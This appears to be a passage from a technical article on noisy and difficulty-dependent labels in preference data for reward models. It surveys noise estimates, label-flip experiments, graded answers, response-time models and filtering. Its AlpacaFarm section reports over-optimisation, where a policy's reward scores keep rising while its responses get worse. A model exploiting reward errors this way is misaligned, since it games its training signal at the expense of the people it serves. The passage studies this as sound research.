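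Some training methods avoid depending on a prompt's scale in other ways. The original version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, scores several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each, and divides the results by the standard deviation of the scores. This cancels any scale shared by all of a prompt's scores, but it also removes real differences between prompts in how much the responses vary. As a result, GRPO stretches tiny differences among nearly equal responses to the same size as large ones.

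Smaller gaps on hard prompts make sense as a form of caution when the developer is unsure which response is better. But if hundreds of annotators have chosen A 73% of the time on a prompt that merely takes a lot of work to check, there is little doubt that A is better, and the small gap needlessly weakens the policy's training toward A. If errors mislead most annotators into choosing the worse response, the gap has the wrong sign, and shrinking it only slows the policy's shift toward that response.

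### Estimates of noise in preference data

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of five public data sets is mislabelled. They use Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

| Data set | Who labelled it | Labels | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
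| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The range is too wide to reflect only annotator carelessness. A flag means that a label was unlikely under the program's predictions, and annotators who follow their preferences with ordinary logit noise also produce such labels. With a utility gap of 0.45 at scale 1, they choose the worse response 39% of the time, even without lapses.

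The format of the data probably matters too. Pan and colleagues score each response separately. Their three data sets with low estimates have ratings for individual responses, while HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons. A good response that lost to an even better one can look mislabelled when the program scores it alone. A rate close to 50% may mean that the program could hardly predict the labels.

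Pan and colleagues argue that the probability of a wrong label depends on the prompt and response, since complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. This is plausible, and most of the experiments on task complexity support some version of it. But differences between whole data sets are weak evidence for it, because they also differ in their annotators, instructions and sources.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, used numerical representations of meaning to measure how similar the two responses in each pair were. HH-RLHF had many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback. Confidence also fell faster in reward models trained on HH-RLHF when Shen and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels, which they take as a sign that its labels were noisier to begin with. Smaller gaps between similar responses would have the same effect, so HH-RLHF may contain worse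 labels, more closely matched responses, or both.

They also tested whether dissimilar pairs are better for training. With the number of pairs held constant, training only on dissimilar ones often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. Projects with larger models therefore have little to gain from dropping similar pairs because they look hard.

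### What happens when researchers flip labels

Researchers can add a known amount of noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. Flipping 30% of the labels has the same effect as lapses in 60% of comparisons, because a lapse is a coin toss that gives the original answer half the time.

| True gap | Better response chosen | After 30% flips | Gap the model learns |
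|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 88% | 65% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 98% | 69% | 0.81 |

The better response still wins in every row, so the ranking survives with enough data, but the largest gap shrinks by 80%. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained four models on each of four data sets. With 30% of the labels flipped, 14 of the 16 combinations kept between 89% and 95% of their original accuracy, but the predicted probabilities moved towards one half.

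The other two combinations, both with the base version of Llama 2, kept 79% and 85% of the original accuracy. These results are worse than they sound, because if a model was originally right 70% of the time, a coin toss would keep 71% of its accuracy.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons can't show whether a reward model has compressed the gaps on hard prompts, because compression leaves the winner unchanged. Predicted probabilities are more informative, but they depend on more than annotator noise. On UltraFeedback, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual results fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped. The model trained on the original labels had been overconfident, and the added noise happened to correct this. Score differences can be too large because of overfitting or too small because of annotator noise, and the two errors may partly cancel.

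These flips were equally likely for every pair, so they can't be used to test the effect of noise concentrated on certain prompts. If the noise were concentrated on legal prompts, for example, it would distort their learned reward gaps relative to those for recipes.

### Noise and over-optimisation in AlpacaFarm

Noise that preserves rankings in unlimited data can still do harm in a finite data set. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator in which language models stand in for human annotators. To imitate human variability, they used 13 differently prompted annotators and flipped 25% of the training labels. They compared this with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. The single-prompt labels differed from the majority of three others 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy simulation.

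With human labels, stronger optimisation first improved the policy's responses, then made them worse even as the scores kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation. The noisy simulation reproduced this decline, but the consistent GPT-4 labels did not. When Dubois and colleagues varied the simulation's components, over-optimisation was strongest with both flips and multiple annotators, but it also seemed present with flips alone.

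A likely explanation is that 10,000 noisy comparisons leave random errors in the scores, and training then pushes the policy toward responses whose scores are too high. Human judges preferred the policy trained on noisy simulated labels to a reference model 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the policy trained on GPT-4 labels and 44% for the model before either kind of training. These models are old and small. If the explanation is right, random errors should be largest on prompts where annotators are least consistent, but the experiment didn't vary noise by prompt.

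### Corrections based on the gap or the prompt

Correcting for difficulty requires an assumption about the source of the noise. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators become more accurate as the utility gap grows, along any curve that rises from 50% to 100%. This covers the ordinary logit and many other models. It doesn't help with hard prompts, because a single curve gives two pairs with the same gap the same error rate, even if one pair consists of recipes and the other of proofs. With two options, noise that depends only on the gap merely changes the shape of the response curve, as with entropy.

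A more direct correction would let the scale μ depend on features of the prompt, such as its topic or the length of its responses, much as it can depend on position in a long session. Random order ensures that position is unrelated to the reward gaps. But the same responses always appear with the same topic, so the model can double μ for legal prompts and halve their score differences without changing any prediction. The scale and scores it learns will then depend on details of the training, such as how strongly it penalises large scores.

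Features of the annotator or her working conditions are safer to use because annotators with different expertise or different amounts of time can judge the same pair. A project can then estimate how much these features change the scale, but it still has to assume that specialists with enough time reach the same scale on all topics.

### Graded answers

Many projects ask annotators how much better one response is than another. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) model these grades with an ordered logit. In their model, the annotator perceives the gap between the two responses' scores with noise, and her grade depends on which thresholds the perceived gap exceeds. They estimate the thresholds and the scores together.

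In principle, grades can separate scale from gap. Suppose annotators answer "clearly better" when the perceived gap exceeds 1 in either direction, and "slightly better" otherwise.

| Case | A clearly better | A slightly better | B slightly better | B clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 2, scale 0.5 | 62% | 11% | 9% | 18% |
| Gap 1, scale 1 | 50% | 23% | 15% | 12% |

In both cases 73% prefer A, but the noisier case has more strong verdicts for both A and B. Reliably telling 62% from 50% takes around 130 labels of one pair, so in practice a project would have to pool labels from many pairs of similar difficulty.

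This argument depends on annotators using "clearly" the same way for every prompt. Annotators who know that a proof is hard to check may hesitate to use strong grades. If their threshold rises from 1 to 2 as the scale falls to 0.5, the first row becomes identical to the second, and the grades no longer distinguish the two cases.

Afsharrad and colleagues use one set of thresholds and one scale for all prompts, so their model doesn't attempt this separation, and its scores will still reflect each prompt's scale. However, the model predicted grades better than standard methods with thresholds added afterwards. On 448 test comparisons with seven possible grades, its prediction was within one grade of the actual one 73% of the time, compared with 49% for the best alternative.

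They also report that wrong rankings became much less severe. The average score difference in these errors fell from 3.8 with the standard method to 0.5 with theirs. That comparison is hard to interpret because scores have no natural unit. They prove that the thresholds and scores can grow together without limit when the model fits every grade, and they penalise large thresholds to prevent this. The penalty can shrink all the score differences, including those in correct rankings. A fairer test would divide the average score difference in errors by the typical score difference in each model. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on the unit, fell by 35%.

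Grades also make some kinds of noise less harmful. Shifting labels by one grade hardly affected average accuracy on a standard benchmark, even when every label was shifted. Accuracy also held up when random grades replaced 25% of the real ones, and the model still learned something useful when they replaced 50%.

### Response times

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model in which evidence for one response or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a barrier. The larger the utility gap, the faster the evidence builds up. The barrier a represents caution, since a higher one takes longer to reach but leads to fewer mistakes. With a gap of d, the choice probability and average decision time are

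P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad)) and average time = a·tanh(ad)/d

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The scale is therefore 2*a*. Sawarni and colleagues treat *a* as known and set it to 1 for everyone. If *a* is unknown, their method learns *d*/*a*.

Decision times can help when annotators differ in caution, but not when long texts make evidence accumulate more slowly. The next table adds a parameter for the speed of accumulation, which the published model fixes at 1.

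| Gap | Speed of evidence | Barrier | Better response chosen | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |

When someone judges a large reward gap hastily, the response time is much shorter. But when a text takes a lot of effort to check, a large gap produces exactly the same choices and response times as a small gap in a text that is easy to check.

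Caution can also bias the method's estimates. If annotators set the barrier twice as high for legal prompts as for other prompts, learning from choices alone doubles the legal gaps relative to the others, while learning d/a halves them.

Reading time is another difficulty. The model separates the time people spend reading the options from the time they spend deciding. Sawarni and colleagues show that small errors in the reading time have little effect on their method, and note that reading time may depend on the text. When both answers are long, most of the recorded time may be reading, so the errors may not be small.

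Decision times help most with lopsided comparisons, where nearly everyone makes the same choice. The published variance formulas imply that a pair people judge correctly 98% of the time needs just over one-seventh as many labels with decision times as without them. For a pair judged correctly 73% of the time, the saving is only about 15%. In tests with a data set of about 500,000 images, the method estimated rewards more accurately than choices alone did. But the researchers generated the decision times from the same model, so we can't tell from these tests whether people reading long answers behave this way.

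### Filtering and down-weighting

A project can remove labels that look wrong instead of modelling difficulty. Pan and colleagues compare each label with the model's predictions for similar texts and leave the least consistent labels out of each training step. On three data sets in which they had flipped some of the labels, this reduced the average squared error on the original labels by 36%, 24% and 11% compared with ordinary training. Policies trained with the filtered rewards also scored somewhat higher on three safety tests. The method worked best when the share of labels it kept roughly matched the share that was correct, but a project with real annotators doesn't know how many labels are correct.

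Random flips are the easiest noise to filter because the flipped labels are wrong. On hard prompts, a minority answer may be ordinary noise, but it may also reflect different values or be the only correct judgement. The table shows the earlier examples after a simple filter has removed half of the labels that disagree with the majority.

| Why the prompt is hard | Choose the better response | After filtering | Gap learned before | Gap learned after |
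|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal quality | 55% | 71% | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Costly to check | 73% | 84% | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| Values differ | 58% | 73% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Annotators misled | 27% | 16% | −1.00 | −1.69 |

The filter adds ln 2, or 0.69, to every gap in the majority's direction. This brings the prompt that takes a lot of effort to judge closer to its true gap of 2, but it also turns a near-tie into a clear preference, removes half of the minority's votes on a contested question, and increases the error where annotators were misled. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when wrong labels follow a consistent pattern.

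Down-weighting hard prompts avoids some of this damage but doesn't correct the gaps. If every label of a legal pair counts half as much, the pair has less influence on the rest of the model, but the choices still split 73 to 27 and the best-fitting score difference is still 1. To correct the gap, a project has to estimate the scale and put it inside the choice probability.

Removing hard prompts altogether is worse. At a true gap of 2, a label at scale 0.5 still gives about 47% as much information about the gap as one at scale 1. Users will also still ask legal and technical questions, and the policy's answers will then depend on scores that the reward model has extrapolated from recipes and small talk. Disagreement is more useful as a reason to recheck the labels. A project could send a random sample of contested pairs to specialists with enough time, and show some pairs to the original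 annotators again, before deciding which labels to correct, reweight or leave alone.
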